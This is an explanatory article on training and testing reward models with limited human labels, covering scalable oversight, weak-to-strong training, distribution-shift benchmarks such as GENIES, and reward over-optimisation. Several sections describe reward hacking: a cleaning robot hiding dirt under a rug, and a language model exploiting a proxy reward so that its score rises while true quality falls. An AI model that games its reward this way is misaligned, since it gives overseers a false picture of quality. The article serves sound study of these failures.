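# Training and checking reward models when human labels cover only some behaviours

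## Reward models, gold labels and the behaviours they leave out

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would judge the response to be. Developers of chat assistants use one as a stand-in for human judges. People compare responses to tens of thousands of prompts, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. It then scores the responses that a language model produces during further training, which are too numerous for people to read. That training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

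A reward model only works if its scores are right for responses that no person has judged. Many of these closely resemble the judged ones. Others are harder to judge, much longer, or about a subject the judges never studied, and their scores may be very wrong without anyone noticing.

### From comparisons to scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a well-documented early example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts. To build the reward model, they took a language model with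 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which turns internal activations into words, and trained the rest to output one number.

Nobody tells the network what number a response deserves. The labels only say which of two responses is better, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. For a prompt x and responses a and b, with r for the score:

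P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the more a outscores b, the closer the probability comes to 1. Training then adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a news story, and the half-trained network gives summary a a score of 1.5 and summary b a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the network gives a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, that the labeller chose a, and 0.27 that the labeller chose b. Using the natural logarithm, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the labeller chose a, and 1.31 if the labeller chose b. Training corrects the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the network gave to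 the actual label, so the unexpected label changes them almost three times as much as the expected one. Once the labeller's choice scores 3 points higher than the other summary, the loss is about 0.05 and the pair hardly changes the scores.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged. The constant can even differ for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 2.3 therefore means little by itself. The network returns a score for any text, and that score does not indicate whether the text is unlike anything in the training data.

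The standard measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the percentage of preference pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The realistic maximum is well below 100% because people disagree. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen labellers, against 72.4% on those in the training set. This small drop is reassuring, but the experiment didn't test the reward model on a new kind of task.

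### Why good labels are scarce

A gold label is a judgement that a study treats as correct, usually because it comes from a careful human or a known answer. A weak label is a cheaper judgement with more errors, from a less able person or model. Which labels count as gold is a matter of convention. The contractors' choices serve as gold labels for InstructGPT, even though a second contractor would have disagreed with more than a quarter of them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement rates between 63% and 77% across three projects of this kind.

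Money is the most obvious constraint on labelling. A long conversation takes longer to judge than a short answer, so a fixed budget pays for either many judgements of short answers or a few of long conversations. Casper and colleagues expect RLHF to work less well on long conversations either way. Expertise is another constraint. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, point out that recent models have needed growing investment in subject-matter experts. Their example is a reward model meant to recognise security holes in AI-written software. Reliable labels for subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive, especially if the holes look unlike those security experts already know.

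Some responses are too difficult for any available human to judge reliably. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Humans could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. Milder cases already existed when they wrote. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time.

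So gold labels are concentrated on behaviours that are feasible to judge. A behavioural slice is a limited part of what a deployed model does, such as answering harmless questions or solving easy problems. Gold labels tend to cover a few slices well and the rest thinly or not at all. Over 96% of the InstructGPT prompts were in English, even though they came largely from real users and Ouyang and colleagues describe them as very diverse. Open-ended text generation made up 45.6% of the prompts and summarisation 4.2%.

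### Scalable oversight

The general name for this problem is scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with the example of a robot that cleans offices. The owner cares about how happy they would be with the office after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can run that inspection after every training episode, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug would pass the check for visible dirt but do badly in the full inspection.

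Amodei and colleagues posed this problem as learning with limited access to the true objective. In their formal version, the robot sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but the final evaluation counts all of them. The robot can simply ignore the unlabelled episodes, but then it learns slowly. The hope is to use them, and one method they list is to train a model to predict the reward and fill in the missing values, as a reward model does for a chat assistant.

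As language models improved, the term "scalable oversight" took on a second meaning. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. They also turned an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra into an experimental design called sandwiching. In this design, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that is more capable than they are at the task, and experts grade the result only at the end. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, cites both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour as motives. Mallen and Belrose deliberately return to the 2016 meaning and treat scalable oversight as a question of cost.

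The two meanings call for different remedies. If labels are expensive, a developer can buy a few and choose carefully which responses to label. If no available judge can label certain responses correctly, more money won't help, and the reward model's behaviour on those responses has to come from something other than direct supervision.

### What can change between training and use

The source distribution is where the labels come from, and the target distribution is where the reward model has to work. Any difference between them is a distribution shift. A test on new examples from the source is in-distribution, and a test on the target is out-of-distribution.

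Prompts are the most obvious thing that can differ between training and use. The InstructGPT prompts came mostly from people trying out models in OpenAI's web interface, and the dataset left out prompts from customers who had built the models into their own products. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that language models trained on prompts from a shifted distribution lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models trained on prompts that matched the test. Reward models may be affected differently.

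The responses can change even when the prompts stay the same. If the better answers in the source data tend to be longer, a reward model can score well by rewarding length, then fail on responses from a model that pads its answers. The problems can also become too hard for labellers to check. The standard that labellers apply can change too. In the InstructGPT project, labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

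Training also shifts the kind of responses the reward model has to score. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were between responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Once that stage begins, the language model drifts towards responses that the reward model scores highly, and these look less and less like the ones people compared. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that scores then become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. Casper and colleagues say that the reward model is inaccurate on responses unlike its training data, and that the language model will learn to produce such responses. The score can then keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

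In practice these shifts occur together. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) transferred reward models between public preference datasets. They acknowledge that the datasets may differ in prompts, response styles, annotation rules and preferences all at once, so they can't tell from their results which difference hurts performance.

### What a test on the labelled slice can certify

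Developers normally check a reward model by holding back some of the labelled pairs and measuring its accuracy on them. This is a sound test for the behaviours the labels cover, but it doesn't show how accurate the model is on other behaviours.

If a reward model has 85% accuracy on held-out pairs from one slice, and that slice makes up 20% of what the deployed model does, the slice contributes 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17 to overall accuracy. The other 80% contributes between 0, if the reward model gets every pair there wrong, and 0.80, if it gets every pair right. Overall accuracy therefore lies between 17% and 97%. A reward model can do worse than guessing, as at the bottom of that range, if it has learned a rule that reverses outside the slice.

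Narrowing the range requires an assumption about accuracy on the other 80%. If accuracy there is 70%, the total is 73%. If it is no better than chance (50%), the total is 57%. The test gives no reason to prefer either figure, and more test pairs from the same slice wouldn't help, because they would only make the 85% estimate more precise.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) considers the case where one has labelled examples from the source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target. It proves that one can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if the assumptions about the shift, together with that data, uniquely determine how the correct labels there depend on the inputs. Hence no estimation method works for every kind of shift, and each relies on an assumption that can make its estimates misleading when false.

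In one version of the 2016 cleaning-robot set-up, the reward is visible on a random subset of episodes, which is a fair sample of the whole however small it is. Here, by contrast, the labels cover only certain behaviours, so accuracy on those behaviours can't be used to estimate accuracy on the rest. If someone is able to judge them, even 100 gold-labelled pairs drawn at random from the unlabelled 80% would estimate accuracy there to within about 10 percentage points, and overall accuracy to within about 8, where the original range was 80 points wide.

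More data from the slice does not in general force the reward model to learn the right thing. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions can fit the same human feedback, even with unlimited training data and correct labels. If the confident answer is also the correct answer in every labelled pair, a reward for confidence and a reward for correctness give identical rankings, so the labels cannot distinguish them. Le and colleagues conclude that a held-back source test shows whether a reward model has learned the source preferences, but a test on the target is needed to show whether what it learned is still useful there.

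### Weak supervisors and strong students

Researchers need a way to study how judges can supervise a model more able than themselves before superhuman models exist, and they need an answer key to mark the results. Burns and colleagues proposed an analogy that researchers can run now, in which a small model plays the human and supervises a large one. They call this weak-to-strong training, and it has three steps.

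1. Train a small model on gold labels, and have it label a fresh set of examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and its answers are the weak labels.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the weak labels only.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on gold labels. This is the ceiling model, and it serves only as a standard for comparison.

Le and colleagues train student reward models on the supervisor's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. If the supervisor assigns an 80% probability that response a is better, the student's loss on that pair is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), where p is the student's own probability for a. The loss is smallest at p = 0.8, so a student that fit perfectly would reproduce its supervisor's probabilities, including the mistaken ones.

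Burns and colleagues argue that a student model might do better than imitate its weak supervisor because a large pretrained model already has good internal representations of many of the things people want judged. If it can write complicated code, for example, it should also have some representation of whether the code follows the instructions. The weak labels then only need to draw out existing knowledge, a process known as elicitation. However, the labels fit predictions of the supervisor's answers just as well, so if the supervisor's errors follow a pattern that is easy to learn, the student may learn it. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data a naive fit should end in perfect imitation. They also list ways in which the analogy makes the method look better than it should. One is that today's models were pretrained on plenty of human-level work, whereas superhuman knowledge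 might be harder to draw out.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

If a weak supervisor scores 60%, its student 66% and a ceiling model 72%, PGR is 6/12, or 0.5, because the student has closed half the gap. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on gold labels. In the original experiments, PGR for reward modelling was usually only about 0.1. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* still used PGR to report its results in April 2026.

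PGR can mislead because it is a ratio. Le and colleagues warn that it can take very large negative values when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 71.8%, the ceiling 72% and the student 70%, PGR is −9, even though the student is less than two percentage points below the supervisor. A high PGR can also mislead. If all three models are trained on one slice and tested on another, where the supervisor scores 54% and both the student and the ceiling score 56%, PGR is a perfect 1 even though the student is barely better than chance.

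That second example also shows that the basic set-up imitates poor-quality labels but not missing ones. The weak labels normally cover the same kind of examples as the test, so an experiment has to deliberately add the separate difficulty of having no labels for most behaviours.

### Four lines of attack

The simplest response is to train on what people can judge and rely on the model to generalise to the rest. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about supervising AI on hard tasks, called the extreme form of this "the RLHF YOLO story" and said he had been sceptical of it, but that people should run the experiment. The InstructGPT results offer some encouragement, since the finished model could follow instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. However, these results concern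 the language model rather than the reward model, and they are a set of examples without a measured rate.

Another approach is to produce the missing labels. An AI assistant can help a human judge by pointing out flaws, on the theory that checking is easier than creating. Leike describes making preference pairs without a judge by deliberately inserting a flaw into a response of unknown quality, so that the altered version is most likely worse than the original. It is difficult to make these flaws resemble the ones that models produce unprompted.

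One can also get more from human labels by choosing carefully which examples the expensive experts see and using cheap labels for the rest. Mallen and Belrose treat this as a budgeting problem in which each kind of label has a price, and ask which mixture gives the most accuracy for the money.

The remaining option is to test on shifts built for the purpose. A researcher takes a field where gold labels exist on both sides of some divide, such as easy and hard problems, withholds one side during training, and then uses it to measure how much carried over. This replaces an assumption in the slice calculation with a measurement. The test works only where someone can supply the withheld labels, and Leike expects that at some point there won't be anyone left to hire who can give better ones.

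## Reward models tested on 69 changes of task

In an early systematic test of this kind, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on one type of instruction and tested them on another, across 69 pairs of source and target. The paper compares this approach to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. A training method that generalizes across many changes people can check is more likely to generalize across changes they can't.

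Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, a language model that Meta released in early 2023. Today's reward models are built on much stronger models, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment is still useful because few others cover so many shifts, and its metrics distinguish a model that lacks a skill from one that has the skill but doesn't apply it.

### Extreme shifts and probing shifts

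Each source dataset had about 650 preference pairs. In most pairs, one response clearly follows the instruction and the other clearly doesn't. ChatGPT wrote all or part of most datasets, so Clymer and colleagues had an undergraduate check samples from seven of them. The student agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average, but only 61% in a dataset about which of two Reddit comments got more upvotes. A training method could use only the source pairs and had to judge the target pairs one at a time, without using patterns across them.

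Some of the shifts are very large, and Clymer and colleagues call these extreme shifts. A reward model trained on Python problems has to judge answers about US history, or one trained on English instructions has to judge responses in Spanish. Other extreme shifts change the difficulty of the problems, the quality of the responses or the setting, for example by moving a maths question into a piece of fiction.

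Each probing shift targets a particular mistake. In one shift, the better response is always the shorter one in the source dataset and always the longer one in the target dataset, which exposes a reward model that has learned to reward brevity. Other probing shifts test for human failings, such as flattery or the errors people make on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one question from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

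### Elicitation and differential elicitation

A reward model can fail on Spanish responses because its training didn't carry over, or because the underlying language model knows little Spanish. To tell these apart, Clymer and colleagues measure three accuracies on each target:

- S is the accuracy of a model trained on the source.
- T is the accuracy of a model trained on the target itself, using whichever of seven methods works best. It estimates what the model is capable of.
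- Z is the accuracy of the language model with no preference training at all. This "zero-shot" baseline picks whichever response has the lower perplexity, meaning the one whose words the language model finds more predictable on average.

Elicitation is S/T, the share of the model's capability that training on the source brings out. Differential elicitation is (S − Z)/T, which counts only the improvement over the zero-shot baseline.

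In one example, a reward model was trained on Python problems and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Here S is 58.8%, Z is 40.7% and T is 93.9%. Elicitation is 58.8/93.9, or 63%, and differential elicitation is (58.8 − 40.7)/93.9, or 19%.

Both numbers look better than they are, because a coin flip on this target would score 53% on elicitation and 10% on differential elicitation. The 10% is positive only because the zero-shot baseline does worse than guessing. Differential elicitation also can't reach 100% unless Z is zero. Here, a model that matched T would score (93.9 − 40.7)/93.9, or 57%. Performance gap recovered avoids this problem by subtracting the baseline from the denominator as well.

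T has its own weakness, since training on the target might teach the model a new skill instead of drawing out one it already had. After fine-tuning on puzzles about ranking objects, a much smaller LLaMA model got 99% of new puzzles right, which Clymer and colleagues considered suspiciously good. On targets like this, elicitation may be low partly because the model didn't have the skill before it was trained on the target.

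### Good at history, bad at following odd instructions

The reward model generalised surprisingly well across the extreme shifts. After training on Python problems, it had 84% accuracy on US history, which is an elicitation of 87%. On problems in a version of Python with altered rules, elicitation was 96%. One could infer from these results that the reward model had learned the general idea of following instructions and could recognise it in any task.

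However, the baseline accounts for much of the history result. Other figures in the paper imply that picking the more predictable response gets about two thirds of the US history pairs right, so differential elicitation is roughly 18%, which is much less impressive than 87%.

The probing shifts gave worse results. In one dataset, the prompt gives an instruction and mentions a reward for breaking it. A simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and adds that answering in capitals would earn $100. Clymer and colleagues report that reward models trained on ordinary instructions preferred blatantly disobedient responses to prompts like these. But their published figures work out to an accuracy of about 50%, so the reward model chose the disobedient response only about half the time, which is no better than chance. That is still a serious failure, because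 a model trained directly on such prompts got 92% right.

On other targets, reward models consistently preferred the wrong response. A reward model trained on Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, scored 13% on one of the Cognitive Reflection Test datasets, while one trained on that dataset scored 100%. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to recognise the kind of person whose writing resembles internet text, and that such a person makes human mistakes.

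The source data matters as much as the target task. The same puzzle-trained model scored 94% on a test of whether reward models favour responses that go along with a user's error, while a model trained on a broad mixture of general instructions and exam questions scored only about 42%, judging by the published figures. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this difference from accuracy on the source data.

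When model size increased from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose on the extreme shifts but, on average, not on the probing ones. This range is too narrow to predict how a current model would perform, but the results don't suggest that size alone fixes the problem.

### Why predictable text scores well

Across the 69 shifts, the trained reward model's accuracy was strongly correlated with the original language model's zero-shot accuracy (r = 0.7), and the two models tended to fail on the same pairs. The reward model chose the response that was less surprising to the original language model 70% of the time, but chose the correct response, which it was trained to do, only 66% of the time.

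This is odd because nothing in the set-up should make a reward model score predictable text higher. Its final layer starts with random weights, and swapping the "good" and "bad" labels in training would reverse its scores.

T was close to 100% on most targets and had almost no correlation with how well training carried over (r below 0.07). This is evidence against one possible explanation, that zero-shot accuracy is high on targets where the language model is more capable.

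The simplest explanation is that the reward models used predictability as a shortcut for judging correctness. There are far more ways to get an answer wrong than right, so correct responses tend to be more predictable. Choosing the response with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, gives the right answer on 78% of source pairs for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. A reward model could have learned this rule from the source data and kept applying it after the shift.

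Clymer and colleagues doubt this explanation. If reward models learn the shortcut from the source, they should rely on it more when it works better there. But the accuracy of the shortcut on the source only weakly predicted how far the mistakes overlapped on the target (r = 0.2). They also trained reward models on sources where the better response was usually the less predictable one. The shortcut theory implies that these models should favour surprising text, which would make the correlation negative, but the correlation disappeared. This doesn't rule the theory out, because many of those sources were narrow and had other giveaways, such as the same words appearing in every preferred response.

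Their alternative is that reward models more easily learn features that are common in pretraining data. An agreeable, helpful tone is very common in that data, so a reward model might learn it even when perplexity itself plays no role. They call their evidence for this weak.

More recent work suggests that pretraining affects what a reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave to such words differed in the same way. Christian and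 colleagues didn't test whether pretraining explains reward models' errors on unfamiliar tasks.

### Can a different training method help?

LLaMA-30B came close to its full capability on many of the 69 shifts, so Clymer and colleagues built the GENIES benchmark from 15 varied shifts on which standard training did badly. The standard method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the pretrained ones unchanged. The table compares LoRA with some of the alternatives. The middle column gives accuracy on new examples of the target task after training on that task, and the last column gives accuracy on the same examples after training only on the source task.

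| Method | Accuracy, trained on the target | Differential elicitation, trained on the source |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 94% | 4% |
| Prompt-tuning (trains only a short artificial prompt) | 84% | −1% |
| Few-shot (puts source examples in the prompt) | 61% | 1% |
| Linear Artificial Tomography (reads internal activations) | 84% | 9% |
| Mass Mean Shift (reads internal activations) | 86% | 12% |
| Guessing | 50% | −1% |

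The maximum possible differential elicitation on these shifts is about 48%, so Mass Mean Shift achieved a quarter of the maximum and LoRA a twelfth. These figures imply accuracies of very roughly 63% for Mass Mean Shift and 55% for LoRA. A developer choosing a method by in-distribution accuracy would have picked LoRA.

Mass Mean Shift comes from earlier work on getting language models to answer truthfully. It leaves the language model unchanged.

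1. Run every source response through the model and record the outputs of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, at the last word of the response.
2. For each head, average the outputs over the good responses and over the bad ones. Subtract the second average from the first to get a direction that points from "bad" to "good".
3. Keep the 48 heads whose outputs best separate good from bad source responses.
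4. For a new pair, subtract one response's outputs from the other's and measure whether the difference points the same way as the saved direction. Average this over the 48 heads. If the result is positive, the first response wins.

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers. Its outputs average (3, 1) for good responses and (1, 2) for bad ones, so the direction from bad to good is (2, −1). For a new pair, it outputs (2, 0) for response a and (1, 1) for response b, a difference of (1, −1). The cosine similarity between (1, −1) and (2, −1) is about 0.95. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, so this head strongly favours a.

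Mass Mean Shift averages over many examples in the hope of finding a direction that already represents something like "this response follows the instruction" in the model. On 6 of the 15 shifts, it performed close to chance or below it. It did worst on science questions where the instruction asked for a wrong answer. The published figures imply that it chose the requested wrong answer only about one time in ten. The direction it found seems to track correctness, which coincides with following instructions in ordinary data but conflicts with it here.

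Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA also comes almost entirely from two shifts: the one from short to long responses and the one about going along with a user's error. Over the other 13, the two methods are about equal. These figures come from the results for individual shifts, which average slightly higher than the summary figures. On the short-to-long shift, LoRA chose the shorter response almost every time. Mass Mean Shift largely avoided this bias but was still right only about 60% of the time.

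The other methods didn't win consistently either. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth-like direction without using labels, scored 4%, the same as LoRA.

A small number of target labels sometimes helped more than any change of method. When Clymer and colleagues replaced just 6 of the 650 source examples with target examples, LoRA's accuracy on the user-error test rose sharply. But on the short-to-long shift, the reward model still favoured short responses even when 10% of its training examples contradicted this preference. Clymer and colleagues suggest it may have memorised the exceptions.

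Methods of this type are still in use. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A simple linear correction to the models' internal activations reduced some biases, using few labels and without making the rewards worse overall, but it did not work well on others. Their method starts from a known bias, whereas in GENIES a method must find the right concept from source data alone.

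### Evidence from other reward models

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* gathers later evidence, mostly about reward models that judge mathematical and scientific reasoning. It concludes that current reward models often fail outside their training distribution, especially those that output only a score.

Changes in the responses appear to lower a reward model's accuracy more than changes in the prompts. The survey takes its main figures from *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), which tested a small reward model on summaries. The model's accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with the prompts translated into French, Spanish or German, and 65.7% with the responses translated instead. The survey attributes the last figure to random word changes, but it comes from translation.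 These results cover only one model and one task, and machine translation may have altered which summary was better.

LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the text by randomly adding, deleting or replacing words. When they lightly corrupted the responses, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy corruption, its confidence fell too. A reward model's confidence may therefore be most misleading on responses that look only slightly unfamiliar.

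The survey reports that reward models trained on standard school and competition maths do well on fairly simple problems but are less accurate on problems from the AIME, a hard American competition. These models can still help train a language model on harder problems, as a later section discusses.

A reward model trained to check steps in maths problems carried over to physics and chemistry, but did much worse in psychology and history. This seems to conflict with the GENIES result for Python and US history, but the tasks are quite different. In GENIES the reward model only had to tell a good answer from a clearly bad one, and predictability alone was enough to do this for most pairs, whereas finding a faulty step in an argument requires knowing the subject.

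Developers can add training data from more subjects. The survey cites several projects where this helped, but it says the improvement mostly covers shifts the developers anticipated when they built the data. They can also use a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the comparisons the survey collects, generative models did better than score-only models built on the same language model, including on unfamiliar tasks. In one comparison, a language model gave 32 answers to each physics question and the reward model picked one. The chosen answer was right about 73% of the time with a generative reward model and 64% with a score-only one.

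### A benchmark for changing preferences

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether reward models can adjust to what a particular user wants. Each of their 1,097 test items has four responses to the same request, written in different styles, such as formal and brief or casual and long. A language model writes a new prompt for each response, which only that response is meant to fit. In one item, a prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also comes in two reworded versions.

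Zhou and Li evaluated 24 reward model set-ups. Best-of-N accuracy was the share of cases in which the right response out of four got the top score. The highest was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing, and came from Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose language model prompted to rank the four responses. Qwen3-235B gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16% of the time. A trained reward model with just 8 billion parameters was consistent 58% of the time and had almost the same accuracy, 49.16%, so the generative approach of prompting a language model had no clear advantage here.

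That smaller model chose correctly in 70% of pairwise comparisons. The best-of-N figure is lower because the right response must outscore three others instead of one.

These percentages can't be compared with the GENIES results or with those of LeVine and colleagues:

| Study | What changes | Score | Guessing would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 15 hard shifts | The task, from a known source to a known target | 12% differential elicitation | About −1% |
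| LeVine and colleagues | The language of the responses | 65.7% pairwise accuracy | 50% |
| Zhou and Li | The style that the prompt calls for | 49.3% best-of-four accuracy | 25% |

The GENIES score is low partly because Clymer and colleagues selected shifts on which standard training had failed. They also controlled the training data, so they could attribute a failure to the shift. Zhou and Li tested finished models with different and often undisclosed training data, so a low score on RMGAP could mean that a model's training didn't carry over, or that the model would struggle with these choices even after training on them. Zhou and Li checked that the maths and code responses were all correct. A reward model could therefore do well without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, or do badly despite spotting every error in an argument. RMGAP's prompts and responses all come from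 language models, so results with real users may differ.

All of these tests use labels prepared in advance. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead start from a large pool of unlabelled prompts and look for the cases where two reward models disagree most. A trusted judge decides only those cases, and the results are used to rank the models. This puts scarce labels where they best separate the models. But it can miss errors that the models share, and the GENIES experiments suggest that these are common, since the accuracies of nearly all the methods rose and fell together across the 15 shifts.

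## When training moves responses away from the labelled ones

The tests described so far scored fixed collections of responses, but during reinforcement learning the language model's responses become less like the ones people compared. This happens partly because the labels have already corrected many of the reward model's errors on responses similar to the labelled ones. Undeserved high scores are therefore more likely on dissimilar responses, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly.

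The resulting over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers had often seen the effect in language models, but measuring it carefully takes many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a way to measure it without them.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

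Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy. Checking the gold score along the way cost almost nothing.

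They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model writes n responses to each prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model.

To measure how far either method moves the responses, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take a response that the optimised model produces, work out how many times more likely it has become than it was originally, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over the optimised model's responses. If every response it produced had become ten times as likely, the KL divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

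KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a curve for each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The original model's score is set to zero. The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how strongly they fade and reverse. Both constants differ between the two methods and between proxies.

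The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, which the table also uses, the peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, n is about 147 and the gold score is 1.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
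| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples, and a developer who continued to 60,000 would lose a third of the peak gold score. Without gold scores, the developer wouldn't notice the loss, because the proxy score keeps rising.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. A safe limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

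Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted.

The curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a very small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge". Its top choice out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Its top choice out of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Few people would rank that answer above the sponge, but the gold model is only a larger reward model, and the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from it.

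### Why the gold score falls

Ordinary noise explains part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus a random error. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score then favours responses whose errors raised their scores. If the gold score and the error are normally distributed and vary equally, a response 2 points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, be only 1 point above the mean on the gold score.

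But noise of this kind can't explain the peak. Under those assumptions, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, so more optimisation would give smaller gains than the proxy score indicates, but never a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length keeps rewarding it after extra length stops improving responses. They treat β as a rough measure of this failure. This is a reasonable reading of the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

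### How labels and model size move the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, so larger proxies did better only because they were less prone to over-optimisation. In the invented best-of-n example, halving β to 0.125 would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double its height.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. Above this threshold, more labels gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

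Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger one gained less because it started out better. Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, which subtracts a penalty from the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. In their experiments, this worked like stopping training early, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They suspect that other training settings might change this.

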